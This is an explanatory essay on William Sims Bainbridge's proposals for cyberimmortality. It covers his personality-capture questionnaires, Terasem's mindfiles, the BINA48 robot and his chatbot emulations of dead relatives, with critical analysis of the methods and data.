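# William Sims Bainbridge on cyberimmortality: recording a personality so that it can outlast death

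## What is cyberimmortality, and how did Bainbridge and Terasem come to promote it?

Cyberimmortality is a person's continued existence as information in computers, robots or networks after their body dies. The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge has argued for it since the early 2000s. He proposes that living people record as much as possible about their beliefs, preferences, emotions, memories and habits. Once artificial intelligence is good enough, which may be decades later, a program would use the record to speak and act as that person would. Bainbridge holds that the person can live on in this way. Critics reply that the program would be at best a likeness.

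Bainbridge calls the first stage personality capture and the second emulation. Fidelity is how closely the record or the program matches the person. In *Strategies for Personality Transfer*, Bainbridge (2006) observed that capture was well ahead of emulation. He called this good news, because people likely to die soon could start recording at once and leave reanimation to others.

Terasem, the American movement whose journal publishes Bainbridge's work, has its own terms for the same two stages. A mindfile is the stored data about one person. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024), Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge describe it as a web-based space for preserving "digital reflections" of someone's essential characteristics. Mindware is software, not yet built, that would turn a mindfile into a conscious mind. In a 2014 passage quoted on the website Turing Church, Terasem's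 co-founder Martine Rothblatt expects mindware to activate the file as a technological twin, or "mindclone".

### Forerunners of the word

The idea of cyberimmortality predates Bainbridge's work on it, as does the similar term "cybernetic immortality". In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) imagined people merging into "super-beings" through direct connections between their nervous systems, and so achieving a kind of technological immortality. They then wrote *Cybernetic Immortality* with Francis Heylighen, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web that dates from August 1993 and was last revised in March 1997. They described a human being as a form of organisation of matter, and held that this organisation can survive a change of material.

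One of their routes to that survival resembles Bainbridge's. A computer system works with its user so closely, and for so long, that it can anticipate the user's every reaction, and it carries on after the user dies. The three men admitted that their ideas were still "abstract and vague", but wrote that cybernetic immortality "can take the place of metaphysical immortality" as a source of ultimate goals and values.

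The computer scientists Bell and Gray gave a more restrained account in *Digital Immortality* (2001). They distinguish one-way immortality, which means preserving and transmitting one's ideas as authors have always done, from two-way immortality, in which part of the person is converted to information and continues to learn and communicate with the future. In these terms, a mindfile by itself is one-way, and Bainbridge's emulation is an attempt at the two-way kind.

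Bainbridge's essay *Progress toward Cyberimmortality* appeared in the Immortality Institute's *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), a collection by advocates of radical life extension. He cited Bell and Gray, but not the Principia Cybernetica page. The essay contains most of the case he has made since. What he calls the structural approach to copying a mind is to map the connections between its neurons. He guessed that everyone alive in 2004 would be dead before anyone perfected it. The functional approach, which works from what a person says and does, could already make copies of low or moderate fidelity.

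Reviving such a copy would require a program that could duplicate human abilities. He thought research on this was "in hiatus" and declined to predict when it would succeed. He concluded that it was time to begin recording people who wanted it and who were unlikely to live until the technology matured. They could be interviewed only while they were alive, even if the software was written decades later.

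In the much bolder last pages of the essay, Bainbridge imagined personalities spread across a computing network, borrowing swimming, flying or burrowing robots as needed, and eventually travelling between the stars in a database he named StarBase. He based all this on the pattern view, the claim that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues.

Two years later he used the word in an article for a wider audience, in the March/April 2006 issue of *The Futurist*. *Cyberimmortality and the future of the soul* (Cimino, 2006) summarised the article for readers of the newsletter *Religion Watch*. Bainbridge now thought that a breakthrough in artificial intelligence might come within a few years, and he saw memorial websites with video clips of the dead as a possible precursor of archived personalities. Much of the article was about religion. He expected cyberimmortality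 to provoke a "harsh reaction from religion", which would be fiercest among poor believers who could not get the technology and might be severe enough to drive its users underground.

### Why a sociologist of religion took it up

This forecast draws on three parts of Bainbridge's career. He earned his Harvard doctorate with research on the social history of spaceflight, and the same interest led to his first book, *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976). In the 1980s he and the sociologist Rodney Stark developed a general theory of religion. In 1992 he joined the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, where he ran the sociology programme and later worked in human-centred computing. There he and Mihail Roco edited a series of reports on "converging technologies", the expected merger of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology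 and cognitive science. In the *Futurist* article he described tools for recording and reanimating personalities as likely by-products of that merger.

He has since left the foundation. Bainbridge and Prisco (2024), in *Terasem's new Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, refer to his three decades there in the past tense. His author's note in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026) lists 31 years of service, which, counting from 1992, means he left in about 2023.

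The theory of religion explains why he saw immortality as a problem for the churches. *The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge, 2005) begins with people seeking rewards, avoiding costs, and looking for explanations of how to get what they want. When they cannot get a reward by themselves, they look for someone to trade with. But no human partner has ever been able to supply some rewards, above all eternal life. People then imagine, or hear rumours of, supernatural partners who can, and some individuals gain status by acting as go-betweens. Over many generations these go-betweens become a priesthood, and then an organisation with a monopoly to defend. On this account, religion consists of what Stark and Bainbridge called compensators, promises that stand in for rewards people cannot obtain.

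The theory depends on the reward staying out of reach. If technology could deliver long or endless life, it would compete with religion's promise. Bainbridge therefore predicted that all but the most secularised religions would condemn transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology, and would try to suppress it. In the blog post *transhuman religion* (2008), a teacher of religious studies read one of Bainbridge's later books as a recantation, because Bainbridge now expected technology to displace religion. Bainbridge had changed his mind about what technology could supply, but not necessarily about the underlying theory.

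He also tried to test the prediction. In a pilot survey, he gave 435 respondents seven short stories about people with radical technological plans and asked whether each plan was good. He first handed out the survey at a transhumanist conference in 2003, then in classes at religious colleges and a secular university. In one story, which comes close to a self-portrait, the head of a computer science laboratory has answered forty thousand questions and hopes that her ideas will influence people after her death. The percentages below show how many respondents called the plan good.

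| Plan in the story | No doubt that God exists | Any other answer about God |
|---|---|---|
| Recording all one's experiences | 77% | 81% |
| Uploading a personality through tests and surveys | 22% | 34% |
| Scanning a mind into a computer, destroying the brain | 10% | 28% |
| Sending a recorded personality to a distant planet | 11% | 27% |
| Average of all seven stories | 26% | 39% |

Firm believers were less favourable throughout, which Bainbridge took as initial support for his hypothesis. The support is weak. He had deliberately recruited religious conservatives and transhumanists, so the gap between the columns is probably larger than in the general population, and people who dislike an idea won't necessarily try to suppress it. The right-hand column is also a problem for his hypothesis. Only about a third of the people with doubts about God approved of the plan most like his own, even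 though this group included transhumanists, and certainty about God can't explain why the rest did not.

The theologian Ted Peters raised two difficulties for forecasts of this kind, which Cimino reported alongside the *Futurist* article. First, Peters wrote that predictions about artificial intelligence had rarely come true and that the brain was proving more complicated than the forecasters had supposed. Progress since then has greatly weakened the objection about failed predictions. His second point, which has held up better, was that Christian theologians had increasingly given up the idea of a soul separable from the body and looked instead to God's resurrection of the whole person. A science that explains the mind by the brain does not obviously threaten that hope. Several of Bainbridge's respondents, however, objected that a computer might hold someone's personality but never the soul.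 Any conflict may therefore be sharper with ordinary believers than with theologians.

### From a lecture in Vermont to the stars

Through his work on spaceflight, Bainbridge had come to expect great changes from social movements. In his account, rocketry began with isolated pioneers, spread through informal networks, became a set of organised movements around 1930 and only then settled into institutions such as NASA. At a NASA history conference in 2001, he presented his theory that a revolutionary transformation must sometimes come from a movement outside ordinary institutions. He wanted such a movement for personality capture, and found an existing one in Terasem.

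Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, founded Terasem with her wife Bina. The name combines "Earth" and "seed", after Earthseed, a fictional religion in the novels of Octavia Butler. It covers three organisations:

- Terasem Movement, Inc., which dates from 2002, holds workshops and runs CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival". The project's stated purpose is to prevent death by storing enough information about a person for future technology to recover them. It also serves as the data store for what Rothblatt calls a mind uploading experiment.
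- The Terasem Movement Foundation, from 2004, runs LifeNaut, a website where anyone can build a mindfile without charge. It also offers storage for DNA samples.
- Terasem Movement Transreligion, also from 2004, is a religious organisation, and it publishes the journal.

Bainbridge's questionnaires first ran on the CyBeRev site. In September 2024 Terasem moved revised versions to LifeNaut, which now offers them alongside standard personality tests.

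Bainbridge's first article in the journal, *Strategies for Personality Transfer*, was based on a lecture he gave on July 20, 2006, at a Terasem workshop in Lincoln, Vermont. Near the end, he outlined a centre for capturing personalities, where participants would spend several days under observation, taking tests and answering questionnaires. They would then continue at home by computer for months and return for an annual check-up. The centre would send them personal analyses, partly to keep them motivated. Participants might also volunteer for experiments, publicity and political work to protect their right to record and emulate themselves. Bainbridge wrote that only a social movement could gather the expertise and enthusiasm to give humanity "a practical route toward immortality and the stars".

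In *Trajectories to the Heavens*, Bainbridge (2007) proposed sending personality files by radio or laser to civilisations around other stars. If a civilisation is 100 light years away, a question and its answer take 200 years. If people instead transmit themselves, with instructions for building a virtual world to house them, they can begin a full conversation there after 100 years. He pictured a virtual city, Cosmopolis, where emulated ambassadors from many civilisations would trade music, inventions and astronomical observations.

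He also calculated how the number of stars within range depends on a signal's power. He reasoned that the power needed rises with the square of the distance, while the number of stars within reach rises with the cube, and concluded that the number of stars grows in proportion to power. His premises actually imply that it grows as power to the exponent 3/2, so doubling the power brings about 2.8 times as many stars into range, which makes his plan stronger than he suggested.

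He saw no need to wait, and by his account CyBeRev was already transmitting low-fidelity files in 2007. He gave four reasons for starting early. First, a nearby civilisation might already be studying our broadcasts. Second, later transmissions could repeat the data at higher power and add to it as capture improved. Third, preparing the files for broadcast would put them in a form suited to long storage on Earth. Fourth, transmitting them would announce a new social movement to the rest of the world. The third and fourth reasons are more persuasive because they would hold even if nobody ever received a signal. The first assumes that there is a nearby civilisation, for which there is no evidence, and that it could reconstruct a person from questionnaire answers.

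### Is it a religion?

To an outsider, much of this looks like religion, with an afterlife, a journey to the heavens and a community of the faithful. Some theologians read the broader literature on mind transfer, including the work of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, as theology in technical language, with its own doctrine of last things. The forerunners at Principia Cybernetica partly encouraged that reading by offering cybernetic immortality as a successor to the religious kind. Terasem accepts the comparison with religion more openly: one of its three organisations is legally a religious body, and its members call themselves "joiners".

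Bainbridge (2008) wrote that he is "not religious at all" in an article about his characters in online games, one of whom worships a moon goddess. He added that he was more radical than most transhumanists because he believed no compromise between religion and science was possible. He seems to think that technology will replace religion by doing what religion only promised, and the title of his 2014 book, *An Information Technology Surrogate for Religion*, is consistent with this view.

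Bainbridge's own theory makes this harder to maintain than he acknowledges. In that theory, a compensator is a promise that stands in for a reward nobody can yet deliver, and a mindfile stored until mindware exists fits that description well. At the close of the 2007 article, he told participants that the people of the future would honour them as pioneers who deserve reincarnation "in partial payment of the great debts the future will owe to us". He says religions begin with this kind of exchange, in which people deal with powerful partners they cannot meet for a reward no one can supply.

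Bainbridge does have an answer: unlike a prayer, a mindfile is a real object that engineers can work on, and researchers can measure how well it predicts what its owner would say. But this supports only part of the promise. Researchers cannot test today whether the person survives, and survival is what makes the word "immortality" attractive.

### The journal as evidence

Most of what Bainbridge has written for Terasem appeared in its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. The early volumes, from 2006 on, focus heavily on law, with briefs from a mock trial over the rights of a conscious computer and articles on the legal standing of people in cryonic storage. Contributors included the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI. Later volumes in the archive are less frequent, with one in 2014, the next in 2020 and another in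 2023. Bainbridge wrote four articles for the journal between 2006 and 2011, then none until 2023.

On December 14, 2024, Terasem relaunched the journal and merged its sister publication, the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, into it. Giulio Prisco and Gabriel Rothblatt edit it, and Bainbridge chairs the editorial committee. Bainbridge and Prisco described traditional peer review as often "slow and restrictive" and replaced it with a light form in which outside experts are encouraged to comment. Two issues followed in 2025 and one in 2026. The 2026 issue has two articles by Bainbridge, one on the Artemis II flight around the Moon and one on the personalities of astronauts.

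A few people write most of the articles. The four issues since the relaunch contain 18, not counting editorials and colloquium summaries. Bainbridge wrote or co-wrote seven of them and Prisco five, so two thirds come from the chair of the committee and one of the editors. The publisher is a religious organisation whose hopes depend on the answer to the question under study.

The journal is open to outsiders and to doubt. At Terasem's colloquium on the day of the relaunch, Beth Singler and Robert Geraci, scholars of religion and artificial intelligence, spoke alongside Bainbridge. The 2026 issue summarises a talk by the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks present AI systems are "digital zombies" and that even a full emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would have no unified experience. In the relaunch issue, Stevenson and Bainbridge reported a design fault in the older CyBeRev questionnaires.

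The journal is a good first-hand source for what Bainbridge believes and how the questionnaires and websites work. It is much weaker support for any claim that the method succeeds, because the people making the claim also run the journal and don't need an independent referee to agree. Bainbridge has also published on personality capture under outside editors, notably a 2003 article in *Social Science Computer Review* and the 2014 Springer book *Personality Capture and Emulation*, and these deserve more weight where they cover the same topics.

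## How does Bainbridge propose to record a personality?

Bainbridge's method is to ask living people tens of thousands of questions and store the answers, along with written memories and a few physical recordings. He chose this method after comparing it with copying the brain itself.

### Why he prefers questions to brain scans

The structural approach assumes that a person's memories, skills and much of their character lie in the network of connections between neurons. In *Progress toward Cyberimmortality*, Bainbridge explained why nobody could map that network in 2004. Magnetic resonance imaging generally missed anything smaller than a cubic millimetre, a space that can hold thousands of neurons, and more powerful scans would endanger the subject. Slicing a dead brain gives finer detail. The US National Library of Medicine's Visible Human Project photographed slices of two frozen bodies,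 but its best resolution was a third of a millimetre, which is still much too coarse. Bainbridge thought that later versions of such techniques might reveal the connections, though only by destroying the brain.

Bainbridge also thought an unfinished brain map would be almost useless. Researchers who had traced a tenth of someone's connections might have no idea what any of them stood for because, as he put it in 2006, deciphering one connection may require a model of all the others. The map may therefore stay unreadable for decades and then become readable almost at once. A functional record, such as a set of questionnaire answers, improves by degrees because each answer has a meaning from the start. If a woman states that she doubts there is life after death, her descendants know one thing about her even if she never answers another question. Bainbridge compared this to a jigsaw puzzle in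 which some parts of the picture become clear long before anyone knows what the whole shows.

Bainbridge argues for recording people now because someone with five years to live can't wait for a complete brain map, and even a few answers given this week are worth having.

The contrast between answers and brains is less sharp than Bainbridge made it. Answers also depend on context. *Consciousness and Culture* (Bainbridge, 2023) notes that "frequent mood swings" might mean one a day in one part of the United States and one a week in another. Brains, too, can be stored before anyone can read them. Bainbridge and Prisco list cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at low temperature in the hope of revival, among the possible ways to carry consciousness past death. A dying person could both answer questions and arrange to be frozen. Answering questions costs much less, and it doesn't depend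 on whether freezing keeps the brain's connections intact.

Bainbridge conceded in 2004 that researchers will not know what kinds of information an emulation needs until they know how to duplicate a mind. Anyone recording a personality now has to guess, which is a good reason to collect many different kinds of data.

### From 20,000 replies to 44,000 questions

Bainbridge wanted his questionnaires to cover the range of ideas in the surrounding culture, whereas most cover whatever interests the researchers who write them. He therefore let the public supply the material. In May 1997 he launched The Question Factory, a website where visitors wrote freely about general topics. He asked them, among other things, what would happen over the coming century. After trying this question out there, he included it in Survey2000, a web survey sponsored by the National Geographic Society, and about 20,000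 people replied.

He then combined similar ideas and edited the replies down to 2,000 distinct predictions, which became a questionnaire module called The Year 2100. The respondent rates each prediction twice, for how likely it is and how good it would be, giving 4,000 answers. The predictions someone rates as good but unlikely make up that person's private utopia. The software can also use the paired ratings to measure the person's optimism in twenty areas of life.

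Ten more modules followed the same pattern of two ratings for each item. Bainbridge gave this inventory in 2006, when the last module was still in testing:

| Module | What the person rates | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Year 2100 | Predictions about the future | 4,000 |
| Beliefs and Beliefs II | Statements to agree or disagree with | 8,000 |
| Wisdom | Statements to agree or disagree with | 4,000 |
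| Emotions | Situations that might cause one of 20 emotions | 4,000 |
| Experience | Experiences a person may have | 4,000 |
| Taste | Foods | 4,000 |
| Association | Connections between pairs of words | 4,000 |
| Action | Things a person might do | 4,800 |
| Self | Adjectives describing oneself | 3,200 |
| Self II | Public-domain substitutes for standard psychological measures | 4,000 |
| Total | | 44,000 |

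At five seconds per answer, the full set would take about 61 hours. Bainbridge experimented on himself and had answered about 100,000 questions by 2004, which he described as a kind of hobby. He recognised that most people would need a better reason to do this, and wanted future systems to offer something in return, such as advice or psychotherapy.

### ANNE and the sceptical audience

ANNE, short for "ANalogies in Natural Emotions", was Bainbridge's attempt at a system for recording a personality. It began with 2,000 situations that provoke emotion. For each situation, the user rated how strongly it would arouse each of 20 emotions, including anger, boredom, gratitude, lust, pride and shame.

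Bainbridge's example in 2004 was a lecture to a sceptical audience. He types the event into a tablet computer and rates it on all the emotions. ANNE compares these ratings with those of the stored situations and lists the closest matches. These might include events unrelated to lecturing, such as a job interview or a first day at school, if they aroused the same mixture of fear and excitement. He can then think about what the situations have in common and what worked before. The program also adds the lecture and his reactions to it to his record.

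By 2006 ANNE was still under development, and the plan had grown to 4,000 standard situations and 1,000 of the user's own memories, for a total of 100,000 ratings. Bainbridge asked users to write each memory as a single paragraph, because people tend to pad a memory with general knowledge that isn't part of it. The modules in the table mostly record opinions and tastes, while ANNE would also record particular events in someone's life and how they felt about them.

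After years of use, ANNE would hold more information about its owner's past reactions than the owner could remember. In 2004 Bainbridge drew the paradoxical conclusion that a computer copy could resemble him more closely than he, with his patchy memory, resembled himself. This is hard to reconcile with his view two years later that projects to record everything a person sees and hears were "too ambitious". His reason was that people remember only a small part of what the machines store, and he wanted methods for picking out the experiences that become part of the person. If forgetting helps make people who they are, perfect recall makes a copy less faithful.

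### Where to start and how to check

In *Strategies for Personality Transfer*, Bainbridge set out eight principles for designing a system to capture personality. Several aim to save effort, for example by choosing cheap methods or collecting data while people do something else. The more important ones concern what to record first and how to test whether the record is good.

Bainbridge advised starting with a low-fidelity record and improving it as technology and money allow. In the first few days at his proposed capture centre, a participant might complete all of The Year 2100 and the first 500 items of Self II. Staff would also film the participant's speech and movements and measure bodily reactions to emotional situations.

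Bainbridge also wanted to separate the core of a personality from its periphery. Psychologists commonly describe people by the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect or openness. Bainbridge included these but warned against the "lowest common denominator fallacy" of recording only traits that apply to everyone. Two people with the same five scores may have nothing else in common. The core should also include a person's central beliefs and distinctive skills, and their own idea of who they are should help decide what takes priority.

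Bainbridge's most demanding principle is to work in cycles, capturing one aspect of a personality, emulating it, evaluating the result and using the errors to improve the record. This conflicts with the advice to record now and emulate later, because people who die before a working emulation exists can't correct it, and their relatives can judge only the parts they knew. The cycle has become more practical for living people, since researchers can already build language-model agents from interviews, as Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reports.

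### How much the answers can hold

Such a record is small, by a rough calculation that is not Bainbridge's. An answer on an eight-point scale conveys at most 3 bits (2³ = 8), so the 44,000 answers hold at most 132,000 bits, or 16.5 kilobytes, about six pages of plain text. If people use only two of the eight points, the limit falls to 1 bit per answer, or 5.5 kilobytes in total. The real content is smaller still, because some answers make others predictable.

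In 2004, Bainbridge estimated that a lifetime of remembered episodes would take up 5 megabytes, about 300 times the larger figure. He based this on the work of Lokendra Shastri, a researcher in Berkeley who modelled how the brain's hippocampal system stores events. In Shastri's model, the memory that John gave Mary a book is a handful of links to John as giver, Mary as receiver and the concept of a book. Bainbridge reckoned that this would take less than 100 bytes. Cognitive scientists sometimes suggest that an adult remembers 50,000 episodes, which at 100 bytes each comes to 5 megabytes.

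The estimate counts the links but leaves out the concepts. Everything the person knows about John, such as his face, his voice and an old quarrel with him, is stored elsewhere in the brain, and nobody knows how much space it would need. The questionnaire figure has a similar gap because the answers mean nothing without the 22,000 items they refer to. Those items are the same for everyone, so one copy is enough, but a person's idea of John has to come from that person.

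On these figures, ANNE's written memories look more valuable than the tick-boxes. A thousand 100-word paragraphs come to about 600 kilobytes of text. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, they would be nine times the most that all eleven modules can hold, though they would cover only 2% of the 50,000 episodes. However, one answer about religion may reveal more than a page about a holiday.

### Answers in the corners

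On the CyBeRev site, respondents answered two questions about each statement by choosing one square in an eight-by-eight grid, with the columns for one question and the rows for the other. There was no neutral option. When Stevenson and Bainbridge reviewed the data, they found that many users had treated the grid as if it were two by two or four by four. In the sample they published, the answers clustered in the four corners. They blamed this on "decision fatigue" from having too many choices and no neutral one.

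The revised versions on LifeNaut ask the two questions separately, each on a nine-point scale from −4 to +4 with a neutral zero. They are also much shorter. Four modules, The Year 2100, Beliefs, Experiences and Self, have 500 items each. With two answers per item, they produce 4,000 answers, or at most about 1.6 kilobytes. For The Year 2100, Stevenson and Bainbridge picked predictions that were still relevant, because some of the original 2,000 had already come true and others no longer meant much.

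Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but people with strong opinions would also choose the corners, and there is no reason to expect honest answers to spread evenly over 64 squares. Stevenson and Bainbridge planned to test the new design against data from LifeNaut. Because they changed the layout and added the neutral point at the same time, they would not be able to tell from a better spread which change had helped.

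The episode also shows a risk in recording people early. People who used the old grid can correct the flaw in their records only if they are still alive to answer again.

### What 5,081 phone users said about themselves

Bainbridge's largest test of paired ratings used the Big Five personality traits. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had published a free set of 100 phrases, twenty for each trait, such as "make friends easily" and "worry about things". Terasem's general manager, Michael Clancy, turned Bainbridge's program for administering the phrases into an Android app. Users rated each phrase from 1 to 8, once for how good it is for a person to be like that and once for how well it described them.

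In the first few days, 3,267 residents of the 50 US states took part. Bainbridge analysed their views of what is good in *Ideal Personalities* (2011), and in 2012 he presented the study in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* as an example of personality capture. The total eventually reached 5,081. These people were not typical Americans. Their favourite quality was being "quick to understand things", and Bainbridge remarked that they had shown this quality by mastering apps so early. He later suggested that they might represent transhumanist culture more than the places where they lived. This matters when judging whether one of them is unusually tidy or sociable, which requires a comparison with people in general, but it doesn't affect the record of any one person's answers.

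Bainbridge reported a correlation of 0.54 between how much people value order and regularity and how much they say they love it. The correlation is substantial, but differences in how much people value order account for about 29% of the variation in how orderly they say they are (0.54 squared), so asking for the self-rating as well adds a good deal of information. It is less clear what the self-rating measures, because people may become what they admire, admire what they already are, or claim whatever sounds admirable. Bainbridge concluded that both ratings partly measure how much someone values the trait. If so, a program built on the self-ratings would partly imitate the person its owner wished to be.

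He also looked for underlying dimensions with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. When he asked for five dimensions, he got essentially the Big Five. He found 15 by keeping every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it explains more of the variation than an average question does. He took this as evidence that five traits are only a starting point for describing an individual. He is probably right, but the number 15 is weak support because the eigenvalue rule is known for keeping too many dimensions. Even if several thousand people answered 100 questions at random, dozens of dimensions would have eigenvalues above 1.

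The data also give reason to be cautious about relying on single answers. Loving order and finding it difficult to get down to work are opposite signs of conscientiousness, so people who claim one should tend to deny the other. Yet the correlation between the two self-ratings was only −0.13, while two phrases that both indicate extraversion correlated at 0.50. Some of the difference arises because the phrases about order and work are not exact opposites. Another likely cause is that some people say yes to almost everything. Bainbridge discussed these "yeasayers" and suggested that their bias may itself be a trait worth recording. An emulation of an agreeable person should perhaps agree often. But the same bias makes it harder to know which of the person's thousands of stated beliefs they really held.

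### What people can't or won't report

The textbook chapter *Personality Data* says that self-reports can reveal thoughts, feelings and intentions that no observer can see, and that some, such as reports of self-esteem, are true by definition. It also lists bias and error among their drawbacks. On this view, questionnaires suit Bainbridge's modules on beliefs and tastes better than the modules that ask people what they are like.

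The best-known bias is social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, which may be especially strong in people recording themselves for posterity. Bainbridge raised this problem and pointed to indirect methods. In one test from 1954, respondents give twenty answers to "Who am I?" and are scored on how far the answers refer to groups or to individual qualities, which they are unlikely to expect. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people respond as well as what they choose. Bainbridge also suggested having people who know the person well fill in the Big Five questionnaire about them. This is probably his best solution, because friends and relatives can contradict a flattering self-portrait. However, the Big Five and Bainbridge modules on LifeNaut record only the owner's view.

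People also change, and LifeNaut lets users take the same questionnaire several times. A healthy forty-year-old can leave a series of records showing which opinions lasted. This is little help to the old and the dying, whom Bainbridge puts first in his argument, because they may manage only one session.

Skills and memories are the largest gap in Bainbridge's method. In the Experiences module, people say how good or bad an event would be and how recently they have had it, but not what happened. A separate program measures how much someone can hold in short-term memory, not what they remember. For memories, Bainbridge relies on written paragraphs, and in 2023 he suggested using personality items as prompts, such as "Recall a time when you were very extraverted." These prompts are a sensible way to reach events that a chronological autobiography would miss, though they depend on what people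 can put into words.

Much of what makes someone recognisable to their family is not verbal. Bainbridge thought that short videos would be enough to reproduce posture and gestures. He also thought that a blood sample could preserve a person's genes, though he expected many years of research before anyone could infer character from them. Habits are harder to record because, as Bainbridge admitted, people may not notice that they twirl their hair or always walk home by the same route, and so can't report it. He suggested specially designed video games that would put players in difficult situations and record what they did. None of the questionnaires that LifeNaut added in 2024 records behaviour in this way.

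## Can a program act like the person from such records?

In 2004 nobody could test whether a program can act like a recorded person, because no program could hold an ordinary conversation. In his essay that year, Bainbridge wrote that research on duplicating human abilities had stalled and that computer vision was still far from matching a sparrow's. Language software could not take over someone's speaking and listening, let alone their thinking. He also described a dispute among researchers over how much language software could do with statistics alone, without rules of grammar or definitions of words.

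Language models have largely settled that dispute in favour of statistics. They learn to predict what comes next from huge amounts of text, and after reading a document about someone they can answer questions as if they were that person, so the lack of a program that can converse is no longer the obstacle. But a model that can talk like anyone can also fill gaps in a record with plausible material that has nothing to do with the person, and its fluency makes that material hard to distinguish from what is based on the record.

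### Rothblatt's experiment

Terasem designed a test long before such models existed. Bruce Duncan, who helped to build LifeNaut, told ArtPublika Magazine that Terasem's "multi-decade" mind uploading experiment tests whether it can record enough of a person's mannerisms, attitudes, beliefs and values, whether artificial intelligence can reanimate a good enough approximation of the person from that record, and whether the result can then move into an avatar, a hologram or a robot.

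Psychologists would judge the software by comparing what they learn from interviewing it with what they learn from the person's recorded interactions, which were used to build it. Rothblatt (2008) described an earlier, more exact version of this test. Two psychologists interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and two more do the same with the software. If both teams agree after comparing notes, with a probability above 80%, that they have met the same consciousness, the software counts as a continuation of the person. Rothblatt used "consciousness" to mean a pattern of thinking and feeling typical of one person, so the test measures how closely the software resembles the person.

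The 80% comes from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire about how much attention people pay to themselves. When undergraduates took it twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.79 on the private part and 0.84 on the public part. Rothblatt mistakenly read this as a probability of about 0.8 that someone will produce the same score twice. The correlation means that students who scored high relative to the others tended to do so again. It does not measure how sure a psychologist should be that two interviewees are the same person.

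Rothblatt based the 25 hours on the counselling that, she said, surgeons then required before operations to change a patient's sex. She admitted that there was nothing special about the number, and suggested that software could replace one or both teams to save money.

A worse problem is that the design has no control. The psychologists should also compare two years of interviews with the same living person, and compare that person with an emulation of someone else of similar age and background. If they often accept the wrong emulation, their acceptance of the right one is weak evidence. Rothblatt also expected developers to try many versions of mindware, and the more versions they submit, the more likely one is to pass by chance.

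Terasem does not appear to have published a result, and it could hardly have one yet. Ruben Novoa, vice president of its religious organisation, wrote in Terasem's journal in 2025 that no true mindware exists.

### BINA48

The nearest thing to a trial was BINA48, a talking robot modelled on Bina Rothblatt. Hanson Robotics began working on it with Terasem in 2009, using a mindfile that Duncan had made by interviewing Bina about her life. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reports that this took more than 100 hours with Bina, while Mental Floss' *Humanoid Robot Thinks Taking Over The World Isn't Worth the Effort* gives 20 hours of interviews.

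The robot's answers are hard to judge because it draws on the mindfile, its own history and facts from the internet. When the Seven Days reporter asked where it got its earrings, it replied "From Martine", which could be true of the woman or of the robot.

Stein (2012) found that BINA48 often answered questions about what it thought with "Too much thinking makes me sleepy." Changing "Do you think you're human?" to "Are you human?" worked better, which suggests that the software was reacting to the word "think". After that it kept up a conversation about politics, religion and discrimination surprisingly well. It sometimes seemed to draw on Bina's experiences, but at other times it departed from them. A reporter's impression cannot show how often it was right. Bina was alive, so the obvious check was to ask her the same questions and have people who knew her compare the answers.

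### Bainbridge's conversations with the dead

Bainbridge started his own trials with a version of ChatGPT-4 supplied by LifeNaut. The software converted an uploaded text into a list of questions and answers. The chatbot relied mainly on that list and used its general knowledge when the list was insufficient.

In the 2024 trials, published in Terasem's journal, the chatbot played John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* from 1937 until his death in 1971. Bainbridge uploaded 20 of Campbell's editorials in two sets of ten. When he asked about kinds of fiction other than science fiction, fantasy and historical novels, "Campbell" confidently listed mystery, romance, thriller and horror. None of those words appears in the set Bainbridge was using. The chatbot also defined science fiction as a "genre", a word Campbell did not use in any of the 20 editorials.

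Finally, Bainbridge uploaded his own article about Campbell and asked the chatbot, as Campbell, for the meaning of his life. The reply included the phrase "pushing the genre to new heights and inspiring countless minds". Few people talk about themselves like this, but the chatbot was drawing on an article written by an admirer.

The following year he uploaded the chapters of his great-grandmother Lucy's published autobiography that describe her two-year journey round the world with her young son. "Lucy" mentioned a broken lamp in Beirut but could not answer questions about what broke it or what happened next. According to the book, the boys had hit a ball through the window, and a neighbour found an identical lamp before the owner noticed. Bainbridge checked the list of questions and answers generated from the chapters and found that it left these details out. Newer models can read a whole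 book each time they answer, so this fault is fairly easy to fix.

The chatbot based on Bainbridge's great-uncle Ernest, who dictated his memories in 1954, had a similar lapse. It could say little about the Dakota branch of the family, although the dictation names the relative who settled there and describes his father's mortgage business. When a second question supplied the setting, a boyhood summer on the Dakota ranch, the chatbot described learning to ride, working as assistant cook and hearing bacon sizzle. Bainbridge does not report whether the bacon detail came from Ernest or from the model, which a grandchild would need to know.

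The conversion can also change the meaning of what it keeps. Bainbridge's grandmother June used to joke that actors are easy to spot at weddings, because an actor "looks more like a wedding guest than anyone else". In the converted version, actors blend in so well that they are "virtually indistinguishable from the regular guests". Bainbridge gives this as an example of paraphrase, but it reverses June's point, which was that the actor stands out by overdoing it. It also loses the joke, which was probably the most personal part of the sentence.

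The case of his grandfather, a surgeon, is harder to explain. Bainbridge uploaded a 1930 article in which the surgeon wrote that intestinal stasis, the slow passage of food through the gut, could be the sole cause of some mental illness. When asked what causes psychosis, the chatbot speaking as the surgeon mentioned thyroid disease, typhoid and influenza, but not the gut. Bainbridge suggested that the chatbot had perhaps checked other sources and found that medicine has largely rejected the theory.

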